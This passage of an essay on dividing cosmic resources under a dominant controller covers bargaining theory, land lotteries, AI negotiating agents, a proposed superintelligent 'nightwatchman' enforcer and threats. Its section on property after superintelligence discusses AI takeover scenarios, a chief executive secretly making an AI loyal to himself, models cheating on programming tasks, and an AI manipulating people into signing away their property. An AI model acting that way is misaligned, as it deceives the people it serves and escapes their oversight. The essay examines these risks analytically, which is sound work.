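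The contract also depends on there being only two parties. If Lewd lived among a thousand Prudes, one of them would have to read the book to keep it out of Lewd's hands, and each would prefer that another Prude do it.

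## Transaction costs and how long bad starting divisions last

Prude and Lewd could make a deal easily because there were only two of them and each knew what the other wanted. Bargaining is harder for most people, who may never find the right partner or may hold out for better terms until the chance has gone. If bargaining cost nothing, people who received the wrong things from a controller could swap them for the right ones, and the controller would only need to avoid giving anyone too little. The more bargaining costs, the longer the controller's other mistakes last.

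### The Coase theorem

According to the Coase theorem, which is based on Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*, people will reach an efficient outcome whatever each person owns at the start, as long as property rights are clear and they can bargain at no cost. If the outcome were inefficient, some change would help at least one of them and harm nobody. That person could propose the change at no cost, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

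Unlike the first welfare theorem, the Coase theorem does not require price-taking or rule out externalities. It covers two people bargaining over one thing, whether a galaxy or a neighbour's factory farm, but it assumes that nothing makes bargaining difficult.

The starting division still determines who ends up rich. When the careless controller ignored which units were near the Sun, group A ended up with all the near ones whether it received them as a gift or bought them from B, but it was much better off with the gift. If people's wants change as they grow richer, the starting division also affects how they end up using the resources.

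Coase seems to have cared more about the obstacles to bargaining than about the theorem. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, points to several signs that Coase did not think he was stating an important new proposition. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, cite Deirdre McCloskey's view that Coase was making nearly the opposite point, that bargaining has costs and so it matters who holds the rights at the start.

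Palm Springs, California, is a fairly clean test because the US government gave alternating blocks of land there to the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner, so both got land of the same quality. Limits on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's land kept almost all housing off it while the other blocks filled up. After the government relaxed the limits in 1959, home numbers and property values on the tribe's blocks caught up with those next door, according to *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*, Turtle Talk's summary of the economist's study. A controller that wanted its gifts to end up with people who would use them well would therefore let holders sell, lease and borrow against them without asking permission.

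### Georgia's land lotteries

In Palm Springs, the legal limits were the main obstacle, and one decision could lift them. Georgia's owners could sell freely from the first day, but most of them held parcels of the wrong size.

In the first third of the nineteenth century, Georgia gave almost three quarters of its land to white settlers in eight lotteries, after taking it from the Creeks and Cherokees and evicting them. The state chose lotteries because land companies had bribed a majority of the legislature in the 1790s, and voters wanted a method that was hard to corrupt. Surveyors divided each area into equal parcels, which ranged from 40 acres in some areas to 490 in others. Officials put the names of eligible residents in one barrel and slips for the parcels in another, with enough blanks to match the number of names, and drew from both. Winners could sell at once without ever seeing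 their land, and the state published lists of winners so that buyers could find them.

This is close to what an uninformed controller would do. Georgia gave secure shares to many people without knowing what each of them wanted, then let them trade.

Bleakley and Ferrie compared average farm sizes in the lottery counties with those in nearby counties, where people had claimed or bought land as they needed it. As late as 1880, each extra acre in the surveyed parcels still added about one acre to the average farm. The effect then faded, but took about 150 years from the lotteries to disappear. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that farms of the wrong size lowered land values by about 20 percent in the late nineteenth century, with estimates ranging from 11 to 22 percent. The 20 percent figure assumes that farms in the neighbouring counties were roughly the right size.

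The market moved whole parcels to new owners quickly. In four counties that the state opened in the 1820s, only about 12 percent of landowners had won the parcel they occupied. Resizing the parcels was much harder. On one page of an 1830 tax list, ten years after the lottery, seven of the twenty farms within the county had exactly the original 490 acres, and nine others had simple multiples or fractions of that acreage.

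Part of the reason is that a sale can hurt the seller more than it helps the buyer, even when both farms are the wrong size. Suppose two neighbouring farms are each 20 acres too small, and the loss from being the wrong size grows with the square of the error, as it roughly does near the best size. Each farm then loses 400 units of value. If one sells 20 acres to the other, the buyer's loss falls to zero, but the seller's farm is now 40 acres too small and loses 1,600. The buyer gains 400 and the seller loses another 1,200, so they don't trade.

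The neighbours could fix the problem by dividing one farm among the farms around it, but several people had to agree, and any of them could demand an outsized share of the gain. They also had to find one another. The published lists went out of date quickly because so many settlers moved west, and farmers who had a bad year often walked away, and then nobody could locate the legal owner.

Alabama and Florida also divided land into rectangular grids, but the federal government sold the parcels gradually, as buyers turned up. The lottery counties seem to have been so rigid because every parcel had an owner from the start, so nobody could expand into unclaimed land. A controller could copy the more flexible system by keeping some resources unassigned between the shares and selling them later, but these reserves would sit idle until sold. Twenty years after the neighbouring lottery, buyers in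 the Alabama and Florida townships near Georgia had taken no more than two fifths of the land they would eventually buy.

### Small shares and large owners

Georgia gave entrants equal chances of winning land. Dividing the land equally would have avoided luck, but in the 1832 lottery for 160-acre parcels, there were about nine entrants per parcel, so each would have received around 18 acres, too little to farm efficiently.

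Goldstein and Salib think that dividing space equally among all persons would raise transaction costs and invite holdouts. They think clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property tend to work best, even if the owners are whoever got there first. On holdouts, they cite the legal scholar Michael Heller, whose 1998 work described Moscow shops that stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks outside, because several agencies and people each held a right that could keep a shop closed.

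The risk rises quickly with the number of owners who must agree. If each of ten owners independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a reasonable offer, all ten accept about 60 percent of the time. With fifty owners, that falls to about 8 percent.

Most of space could probably be divided among a million recipients, the number that the earlier estimates of moral diversity favour, without breaking it into useless fragments. If a billion galaxies were within reach, each recipient could have a thousand whole ones. Dividing resources closer to home might leave useless fragments. The Milky Way has perhaps 100 billion stars, or about a dozen for each person alive today, and sites on Earth are even harder to share. These nearby places are also the ones that people with satiable values would want most.

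Goldstein and Salib worry less about large owners. They argue that trade can undo a very unequal start, and point out that Rockefeller's Standard Oil and the steel company that grew out of Carnegie's business both lost their early dominance. An owner who hoards a resource also encourages others to invent substitutes for it. The oil example is weaker than it looks, because it took a US Supreme Court order to break up Standard Oil in 1911. Under a dominant controller there would be no such court unless the controller set one up and obeyed it. Substitutes also wouldn't help people who want the Milky Way itself.

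The US government's spectrum lotteries show that small starting shares can take years to combine through trade. From 1984, the Federal Communications Commission used lotteries to award cellular telephone licences in all but the largest markets. Entrants needed little ability to run a network, and the Commission received nearly 400,000 applications. In a well-known case from 1989, a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. As the Coase theorem predicts, the licence went to a company that could use it, and the dentists kept the money. But the licences were local, and phone companies spent much of the next decade and beyond combining them into national networks. In 1993, Congress authorised auctions instead.

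Spectrum also produced a remedy for holdouts. Neighbouring frequencies are worth more together, so a broadcaster in the middle of a band can block everyone else's plans. Bleakley and Ferrie describe a proposal by the economist Paul Milgrom and colleagues to treat each broadcaster as owning a right to some bandwidth instead of to particular frequencies. The government could then move stations around, and no single one would be essential. The Commission ran an auction on these lines in 2016 and 2017. A controller could similarly grant recipients a certain amount of starlight or matter of a given kind within a region, without naming the stars. This would not work for a group that wanted one particular star.

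### Private information

Two people can meet, talk at no expense and still fail to make a worthwhile deal, because neither knows how much the thing is worth to the other. Suppose Annie owns a moon that both she and Bob hold sacred. Each values it at somewhere between 0 and 1 galaxy, with every value equally likely, and each knows only their own figure. Write s for Annie's value and b for Bob's. If b is larger than s, a sale would help both of them. A positive difference of x between the two values has probability density 1 − x, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be

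∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6 of a galaxy.

This average includes the half of cases in which Annie values the moon more and there is nothing to gain.

Annie will be tempted to ask for more than she would really accept, and Bob to offer less than he would really pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the ranges of their possible values overlap, no procedure can be voluntary, run without outside money, give both sides a reason to be honest, and complete every worthwhile sale. The proof covers every form of haggling because, whatever the rules, a trusted coordinator could ask both people for their true values, work out what they would have done under those rules, and carry out the result. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which people report their values honestly.

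In one procedure for getting honest reports, Bob pays the value that Annie reports, and Annie receives the value that Bob reports. Neither can improve their own price by lying. But Annie receives b while Bob pays only s, so an outsider has to supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the sale. This subsidy averages 1/6 of a galaxy, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller one would be enough.

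Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only if Bob's value exceeds Annie's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this, in which both name a price at the same time and, if Bob's is higher, trade at the midpoint. If the moon is worth s to Annie and b to Bob, her best strategy is to ask for 2s/3 + 1/4 and his is to offer 2b/3 + 1/12. When it is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a trade would have gained them 0.2 between them.

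| Procedure | When the moon changes hands | Average gain | Share of full gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | b above s | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best self-financing procedure | b at least 1/4 above s | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s below 1/2 and b above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | b at least 1/2 above s | 1/12 | 50% |

About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail under the best procedure, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so only 16 percent of the value is lost. The fixed price, which comes from *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019), does nearly as well, and nobody has a reason to lie about whether they accept it. The broker shows why it would be bad for the controller to run the only marketplace. If the controller charges the most profitable fees, it destroys half the gains and keeps half of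 what remains.

Other distributions of values can be worse for the traders. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best self-financing procedure always captures at least half of the full gains, and in some cases no more than half. Previously, this worst-case share was known only to lie between 32 and 74 percent. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to markets where many buyers and sellers must be matched.

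For ordinary resources, the losses would probably be much smaller. Traders gain from lying about their values by moving the price, and *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies how this incentive weakens as the market grows. In Kang and Vondrák's model, the losses vanish in large markets even with a fixed price. The theorem also concerns a single indivisible good, and the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that efficient trade can become possible if the parties can trade any quantity. Distant galaxies have many owners and close substitutes, unlike sacred moons, ancestral valleys and treaties between two large blocs. Many of the most important moral trades, such as paying one particular group to stop doing something, also lack them.

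A controller could pay the subsidy, because it is the kind of outsider that the theorem's setting lacks. The subsidy would go to the traders, so nothing would be wasted. But it rewards collusion. If Annie reported 0 and Bob reported 1, Annie would receive a whole galaxy and Bob would pay nothing. They could then divide the galaxy and repeat this the next day.

Choosing a better starting division may be cheaper. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer proved that co-owners with private values can often settle efficiently, without a subsidy, who should have the whole thing, provided that no one owns too much of it at the start. Suppose Annie owns a fraction r₁ of the moon and Bob owns r₂. With the same equally likely values, a voluntary and efficient procedure exists if

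r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3,

which means that each must own at least about 21 percent. If Annie owns all of it, the left side is 1 and the condition fails, as Myerson and Satterthwaite found. If they own half each, it is 1/2. They can then each name a sum, and whoever names more takes the moon and pays the other half of that sum. Each will name two thirds of their true value, so the moon always goes to the person who values it more, and both expect to do better than by keeping a half share.

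Co-ownership works because neither person knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling, so the seller's temptation to exaggerate the value partly offsets the buyer's temptation to understate it. This result counts against reading the Coase theorem to mean that starting points don't affect efficiency. It also qualifies Goldstein and Salib's objection to fragmented ownership. Moscow's shops stayed empty because many people each had a veto, whereas a bidder can usually buy a listed company with a million owners without persuading all of them. For a place that several groups are likely to want, a controller might do better to hand out shares in the whole, with a buyout rule, than to divide the place or give it to one group.

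### Attachment to what people already have

Even when trading is easy, people may hold on to whatever the controller happens to give them. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested this with 44 students at Cornell University. They first ran practice markets in tokens that the students could redeem for set amounts of cash. Theory predicted 11 trades in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. They then gave half the students coffee mugs that sold for about $6 in the campus shop. Because they had chosen the owners at random, about half the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The typical owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, and the typical buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

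The rules and the students were the same in the token markets, so haggling costs can't explain the difference. Another experiment ruled out the idea that mug owners asked for more because they felt richer. Some students, called choosers, had no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money, the same options sellers had. The typical seller wanted $7.12, while the typical chooser took the money at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay.

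If this carries over to galaxies, an arbitrary gift could shape the future long after trading became free. A group that received a particular star might grow attached to it and refuse offers it would have accepted before the gift. It isn't clear that this would be a failure. If the attachment is a real preference, keeping the star is efficient once the gift has been made, although the controller has partly created the values it meant to leave alone. If the attachment is a bias that people would disown on reflection, the missed trades are a real loss.

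Trading experience seems to weaken the endowment effect. John List reported in 2003 that experienced dealers in sports memorabilia swapped randomly assigned objects about as often as theory predicts, while ordinary collectors swapped theirs far less often. A controller could also avoid creating some attachments by first giving people general purchasing power and then letting them bid for galaxies in an auction, as Dworkin's shipwreck survivors use clamshells to bid for their island's resources.

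### What AI delegates would make cheaper

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought expect superintelligent delegates to make transaction costs tiny compared with the gains from trade. In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues deliberately leave superintelligence aside and examine a nearer-term version of the idea, in which AI agents search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Goldstein and Salib take "Coasean singularity" to mean a world where any inefficient allocation "will be bargained away", so the main remaining question is who starts with what.

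Much of this seems right. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents can learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent can compare thousands of possible partners where a person would sample a few. It can also help people find out what they want, for example by noticing that a house buyer keeps choosing homes near parks. That would make some older designs practical, such as matching systems that need everyone to rank thousands of options. Such agents would have solved much of Georgia's problem with missing neighbours, and they could have worked out a plan for redrawing a whole district's farms at once, though the farmers would still have had to agree to it.

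In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade real goods for its employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*, the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then haggled for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service.

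Anthropic's experiment shows that AI agents can find trading partners and agree terms in deals of about $22 between colleagues who wanted to clear out their cupboards. It is weak evidence about deals in which the buyer and seller each have strong reasons to mislead the other. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, and TokenFeed's *Anthropic let AI agents run a marketplace* reports that people whose agents used more advanced models got better deals and did not notice. Zhu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 when they had language models bargain over consumer goods. Some models got much better terms than others, and some overspent their budgets or accepted bad deals.

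These differences would matter a great deal under a dominant controller, because the controller would probably supply the delegates. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace lends to its visitors and may steer toward its own interests. If every recipient negotiated through the controller's AI, the controller would be in the position of the profit-seeking broker and would also know everyone's lowest price. A recipient without an independent adviser of comparable quality might therefore get much less from their share than it appears to be worth.

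Easy bargaining also creates some problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person, and millions of delegates could overwhelm one another with offers in the same way. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to respond to clever agents by making prices harder to compare, and they treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

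Goldstein and Salib discuss information problems together with transaction costs and expect AI to reduce both, though they acknowledge that information problems can persist when transaction costs are low. It seems better to treat the two separately. The loss in the moon example arises because Bob gains by hiding how much he wants the moon, not from difficulty communicating or poor reasoning. A superintelligent delegate acting faithfully for Bob would hide it too. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) applies the same concern to patent negotiations, labour contracts and international agreements, where the parties bargain over several linked issues at once.

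Better predictions would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. If AI models of Annie and Bob narrowed the possible range of both values from a whole galaxy to a tenth of one, the average loss would also fall to a tenth of its size. But if the models showed with certainty that Bob's value was above Annie's, any price between the two would work.

Proving values would help more than predicting them. Suppose Bob's delegate could prove to Annie's how much Bob values the moon. If he values it little, he will want to prove this to get a lower price. Annie will then suspect that anyone who proves nothing has a high value, so people with middling values will have reason to prove theirs too, until almost everyone's value is known. This would need a reliable way to read a person's values, and people would have to accept that much exposure. Anyone who saw it coming could also change their values beforehand,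 as with the contract for shared goods.

Delay may be the hardest transaction cost to remove. Shahidi and colleagues note that people usually settle because their time is scarce, whereas an agent limited only by computing power can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep going much longer. A seller who really values something highly can prove it by turning down offers and accepting the losses from delay, which a bluffer would find harder to justify. If those losses build up a hundred times more slowly, the seller may have to wait a hundred times as long to prove the same thing, and the parties would lose about as much value as before. Patient delegates also make good holdouts, because the owner of one essential parcel loses little by waiting while everyone else's project stands still and more of the universe moves out of reach.

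## Enforcing agreements and ruling out threats

Patient delegates may negotiate for a very long time, but a bargain has value only if both sides keep it. A swap of one galaxy for another is finished once the new owners move in, but many moral trades take much longer. Paul has to go without meat year after year, and Victoria has to keep giving. Each can be tempted to quietly stop doing their part while still benefiting from the other's. Today courts and reputations discourage this, but both work badly over very long distances.

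### Two million years to catch a cheat

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines a bargain between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on *hedonium*, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers. (Earl might want copies in both galaxies in case a disaster destroys one of them.)

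Earl would find it hard to check that Andy was doing his part. From space, a computer running hedonium probably looks much the same as one running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he might not learn that Andy was cheating until 2 million years later. Earl would have been making hedonium all that time, and stopping would not undo that. Warning Andy's other trading partners could take longer still.

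The delay matters less in longer deals. Suppose Earl's hedonium is worth 2 to Andy every million years, and Andy gives up 1 over the same period to run the copies. If Andy is honest, he gains 1 every million years. If he never runs any copies, he gains a total of 4 over the two million years before Earl finds out and stops. Andy therefore does better by being honest if he expects the deal to last more than 4 million years, which is short compared with the life of most stars. Very patient partners in a slow, long deal might keep their agreement without an enforcer.

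Other deals would break down. If Earl and Andy use up their resources quickly, Earl will have nothing left to withhold by the time he hears the news. If both know when the deal will end, Andy can cheat without risk in the last 2 million years. Earl will expect this and stop early, so Andy will cheat earlier, and by the same reasoning, the deal fails from the start. If Earl never learns to tell the two kinds of computer apart, no deal is long enough to keep Andy honest.

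People could sometimes avoid having to enforce promises by trading property instead. Earl could give Andy some star systems near Earth in return for some in Andromeda, and each could send his own machines to run what he received. That wouldn't help when one side wants to change how the other treats its own people, as when someone who cares about digital minds pays a neighbour who has some to treat them well. After a swap, someone would also have to protect the new owners' property.

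### A common enforcer

Within a country, the government enforces contracts and protects property. Nobody does this reliably between countries, and Forethought calls the same condition in space *galactic anarchy*. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear about it and prepare a response. Each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and let others punish the aggressor. Enforcement would therefore have to be local, and it would have to prevent the worst offences rather than punish them afterwards.

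A supplement on space governance to *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, mentions in passing that every probe sent to settle another star could carry a superintelligent AI as a "nightwatchman". Forethought develops the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people's property, contracts and safety and does nothing else. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

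1. People choose the nightwatchman's design and rules before any probe leaves the solar system. They may need to delay the launches to allow time for reflection, and to learn which dangers mature technology will bring.
2. In each new colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else. To do so it may have to monitor heavy industry and the creation of other superintelligent AIs, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
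3. It stops any probe from leaving unless the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys rules against wasteful racing.
4. It prevents prohibited activities. This probably requires the nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, to audit how colonists use computers and other resources.
5. People in different star systems who want a binding agreement can appoint the nightwatchman to monitor and enforce it.
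6. It might also collect taxes and spend them on public goods.
7. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote for a new prohibition, and it learns of any newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

The prohibitions would cover seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and endangering the whole universe. A reckless colony might, for instance, be able to trigger *false vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought wants enforcement to be perfectly reliable because there would be so many colonies. With a billion galaxies and a million inhabited systems in each, a one-in-a-trillion chance of each system going rogue would lead to about a thousand rogue systems.

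Earl and Andy could appoint the nightwatchmen in both galaxies. The one in Andromeda would inspect Andy's computers from close by and stop a breach at once. Earl would not have to wait for news, only trust the nightwatchman's design, which he could have studied before the probes left.

A dominant controller could set up the nightwatchman far more easily than many rival powers could. The rivals would all have to agree on a design before anyone launched, and a power that refused could race ahead and claim the best galaxies. The controller could make the nightwatchman a condition of every share and have it running before the first trade. This may be the best reason to think that a controller who gives away shares could recover more of the gains from moral trade than people would achieve in a world where nobody had ever held so much power.

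### Doubts about the nightwatchman

Forethought warns that the scheme would lock in whatever rules the nightwatchmen enforced. Moral progress could end if those rules forbade too much and were hard to change. If they forbade too little or were easy to change, rogues would be able to evade or rewrite them. The scheme also relies on legitimate authorities to make changes. A dominant controller would appoint these authorities, and a bad appointment could last as long as the rules did.

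Identical nightwatchmen would also be a single point of failure, because they would share any bug and be stronger than everyone they watched. Using different designs would make it less likely that all of them are flawed, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With a hundred designs, each used in a hundredth of the colonies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one design is flawed, though probably only one or two. Many designs are therefore safer if a flawed nightwatchman harms only its own colony, but one design is much safer if a single failure could let someone destroy the universe.

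Enforcement could also reduce privacy, because a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system to prevent the worst offences. Forethought accepts that this probably makes the future less valuable for people with certain ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy. They would lose something before any trading began, and it isn't clear that anyone could compensate them.

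Forethought suggests two ways to limit the damage. Surveillance could be strict for dangers such as vacuum decay and lax for minor offences such as tax evasion. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that point. But nothing would then stop a colony from creating suffering or enforce long-term moral trades. Andy, for example, could delete the copies of Earl the next day without Earl ever finding out.

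The proposal depends on proof that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Forethought argues that nobody should trust a government with such power today, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exactly specified remits. If that turns out to be impossible, Forethought would probably oppose the proposal.

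Enforcing moral trades makes it harder to keep the nightwatchman's role narrow. It can prevent illegal launches by watching factories and launch sites, but to confirm that Andy's computers are running copies of Earl, it has to look inside minds. Andy agreed to this when he signed, but the copies did not. To enforce a ban on astronomical suffering, the nightwatchman would have to inspect even the computers of people who had signed nothing. Someone would also have to settle disputes about what an agreement means, such as whether copies that have learned and changed for a million years are still the copies Earl paid for.

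### Whether property would survive at all

A share is worth having only if a title to a galaxy will still be honored after superintelligent AI arrives. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it probably won't be. Property rights depend on somebody's power to defend them. Without that power, they are just "entries in government databases that are already routinely ignored". The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had a stronger army and took it. Similarly, the head of an AI company who had made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself wouldn't resign just because the board pointed out its legal right to dismiss him.

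The essay predicts that an AI with its own goals would keep the universe for itself. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, because that often takes fewer resources than war, but they would have no reason to extend the same respect to humans. Even an AI that wanted the best for humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. *Dos Capital* raises similar doubts about ownership of galaxies, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

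In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody gets anything if AI systems pursue goals of their own. But he thought they might instead follow the specifications that companies publish for them, which tell them to serve users and obey national law. The new order could then develop out of the existing one, and money could keep its value. He argued that secretly reprogramming the AI to obey one person would be hard, because that person would have to replace the company's safety researchers with extremely competent stooges and keep everyone else from noticing.

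Other readers were not convinced. One pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they haven't really absorbed their specifications. The same reader said that Stalin came to power largely by appointing loyalists to key posts, and that the head of an AI company may already have more control over who holds such posts than Stalin did. Another thought a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world even if its chief executive couldn't do so alone.

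Alexander also considers a more generous outcome in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where AI systems might rule like benevolent gods and level out inequalities of wealth. He isn't optimistic, because it would require companies to tell their AIs to use their own moral judgement.

The argument from endowments assumes that the controller's AI obeys the controller, and that the controller wants to give shares away and won't take them back. This sets aside the worry about AIs with their own goals, but it also removes Alexander's main reason for expecting property to survive, which is that many people will still have enough power to obstruct a takeover. Under a dominant controller, those people have already lost that power, and recipients own only what the controller's enforcer protects.

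*On Owning Galaxies* raises the danger that a sufficiently advanced AI could find a way to get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding form. Perfect enforcement would make this worse, because a nightwatchman that enforced every signature would enforce those too. Courts today can refuse to uphold contracts made through fraud or duress, and a nightwatchman would need similar rules.

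### Alice, Bob and the animals

A *threat* is a conditional promise to do something another party thinks is bad, made to extract a concession. In the main example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with 100 units of resources and value each unit they use at 1. Every unit Alice spends on mistreating animals is worth −5 to Bob. She threatens to spend 10 units this way unless he gives her 40.

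| Outcome | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 100 |
| Bob pays | 140 | 60 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 90 | 50 |

Bob would rather have 60 than 50, so he pays. He would have been far better off if Alice had not been there, but an observer who saw only the payment could mistake it for an ordinary moral trade, because Bob gives up resources, Alice leaves the animals alone, and both prefer this to the alternative.

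If Alice couldn't bind herself, Bob might refuse to pay, because she would then lose 10 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A perfect enforcer would make her threat credible. She could sign a contract with a third party that obliges her to mistreat the animals if Bob doesn't pay, and the nightwatchman would enforce it.

Bob could also bind himself never to pay. If Alice knew this, she would have no reason to threaten him. But suppose she knows only that he has done so with probability q. Her expected gain from making the threat is

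40(1 − q) − 10q,

which is positive if q is less than 0.8. She would therefore make threats even if nearly four out of five of her targets would refuse, and in each of those cases the animals would suffer. Nobody in this example is irrational, and nobody has broken an agreement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a small number of executed threats could cancel the gains from trade, because on many views bads weigh more heavily than goods. Some bad things may also simply be cheaper to make than anything good enough to compensate for them. Suppose a fraction f of all resources goes into executed threats, and each of those units does w times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The total is then

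(1 − f) − w·f,

which falls to zero when f = 1/(1 + w). If bads and goods weigh the same, people would have to spend half of all resources on threats to cancel the good. If a unit of bad weighs a hundred times as much, just under 1 percent is enough.

Threats can also do harm when everyone gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they would lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it. In the example, no animal was harmed, but Bob lost 40 percent of what he owned. If his values were linear and he had planned to fill his galaxies with good lives, 40 percent of those lives would never exist.

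The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed a partial defence called surrogate goals in 2018. Bob would make himself mind something harmless, such as the manufacture of a certain kind of metal sphere, as much as he minds cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten him just as effectively with making spheres, and if bargaining failed she would make them instead of harming animals. However, Alice would have to believe that Bob really minded the spheres, and Bob would still lose his 40 units whenever he gave in.

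A law against threats would protect him better. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to such a law or that it would remain stable. Alice expects to profit from threats, so she has a reason to vote against the law unless somebody pays her to give them up. A dominant controller wouldn't need her vote. It could ban threats before giving anyone a share, when nobody yet has the resources to carry one out. The enforcer would still have to recognise threats, though.

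### Threats that look like offers

Paul's bargain with Victoria is an offer because he was eating meat anyway. If he had started only so that she would pay him to stop, it would be a threat. Both cases can be made to sound like extortion, since he will go on doing something she finds terrible unless she gives money to the poor. The contract and everything Paul does afterwards could also be identical. To tell the two apart, the nightwatchman would have to know what Paul would have done without Victoria, and Ord worried that Paul himself may not know.

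An enforcer that could answer this would still need a view about people's rights. *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu, 2007) begins with Basu's mugging as a student in Delhi, when a man with a knife demanded his watch. Basu had a choice, since he could have kept the watch and lost his life, so coercion can't simply mean the absence of choice.

Basu then imagines taking an evening walk in a dangerous neighbourhood. The evening is worth 100 to him if nothing happens and 0 if a mugger takes everything. He thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so he expects 50. In the event, the mugger takes only his watch, which is worth 40, leaving him with 60. He has done better than he expected, but hardly anyone would say that he gave up the watch voluntarily, because he was entitled to the full 100. Whether someone has been coerced depends on a *moral baseline*, meaning what that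 person had a right to, and people who agree about every fact can still disagree about that baseline.

Moral trades are especially likely to produce such disagreements. If Victoria thinks nobody has a right to eat animals, even Paul's honest offer will seem to her like the mugger's. She may accept it as the lesser evil, while he thinks he is making a generous concession. The nightwatchman could not learn from surveillance which of them was right.

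Courts sometimes have to choose a baseline too. In a 1903 case that Basu describes, a ship in danger asked a tug for help, and the tug's master demanded £1,000, take it or leave it. The ship's master agreed but later went to court, which threw out the agreement and ordered him to pay £200. The tug's terms were better for the ship than being left in danger, so the court evidently used a different baseline.

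People can also coerce others while staying within their own rights. Basu imagines a village with a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. Suppose buying from the merchant is worth 10 to the labourer, and the landlord offers him a job that would leave him 8 worse off, so he would normally refuse. But the landlord announces that he will stop trading with the merchant if the merchant serves the labourer after he refuses the job. The merchant needs the landlord's trade more than the labourer's, so he would turn the labourer away, leaving him with nothing. The labourer therefore takes the job and ends up with 2 instead of 10, although the landlord has only used his freedom to choose whom he trades with.

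An owner of many galaxies could do the same to a small owner by telling everyone else not to deal with the small owner. A rule against violating people's rights would not cover this, and a rule against all boycotts would forbid people from avoiding partners whose conduct they find immoral.

What counts as a threat also depends on the victim's values. The controller could ban torture without studying anyone's values, since nearly everyone objects to it. But someone could threaten to build a thousand statues that mock Annie's god, which everyone else might find harmless or even funny. If the controller didn't know her religion, it would see only a proposed building project and a payment to cancel it. To protect her, it would have to learn her values, which the endowment scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

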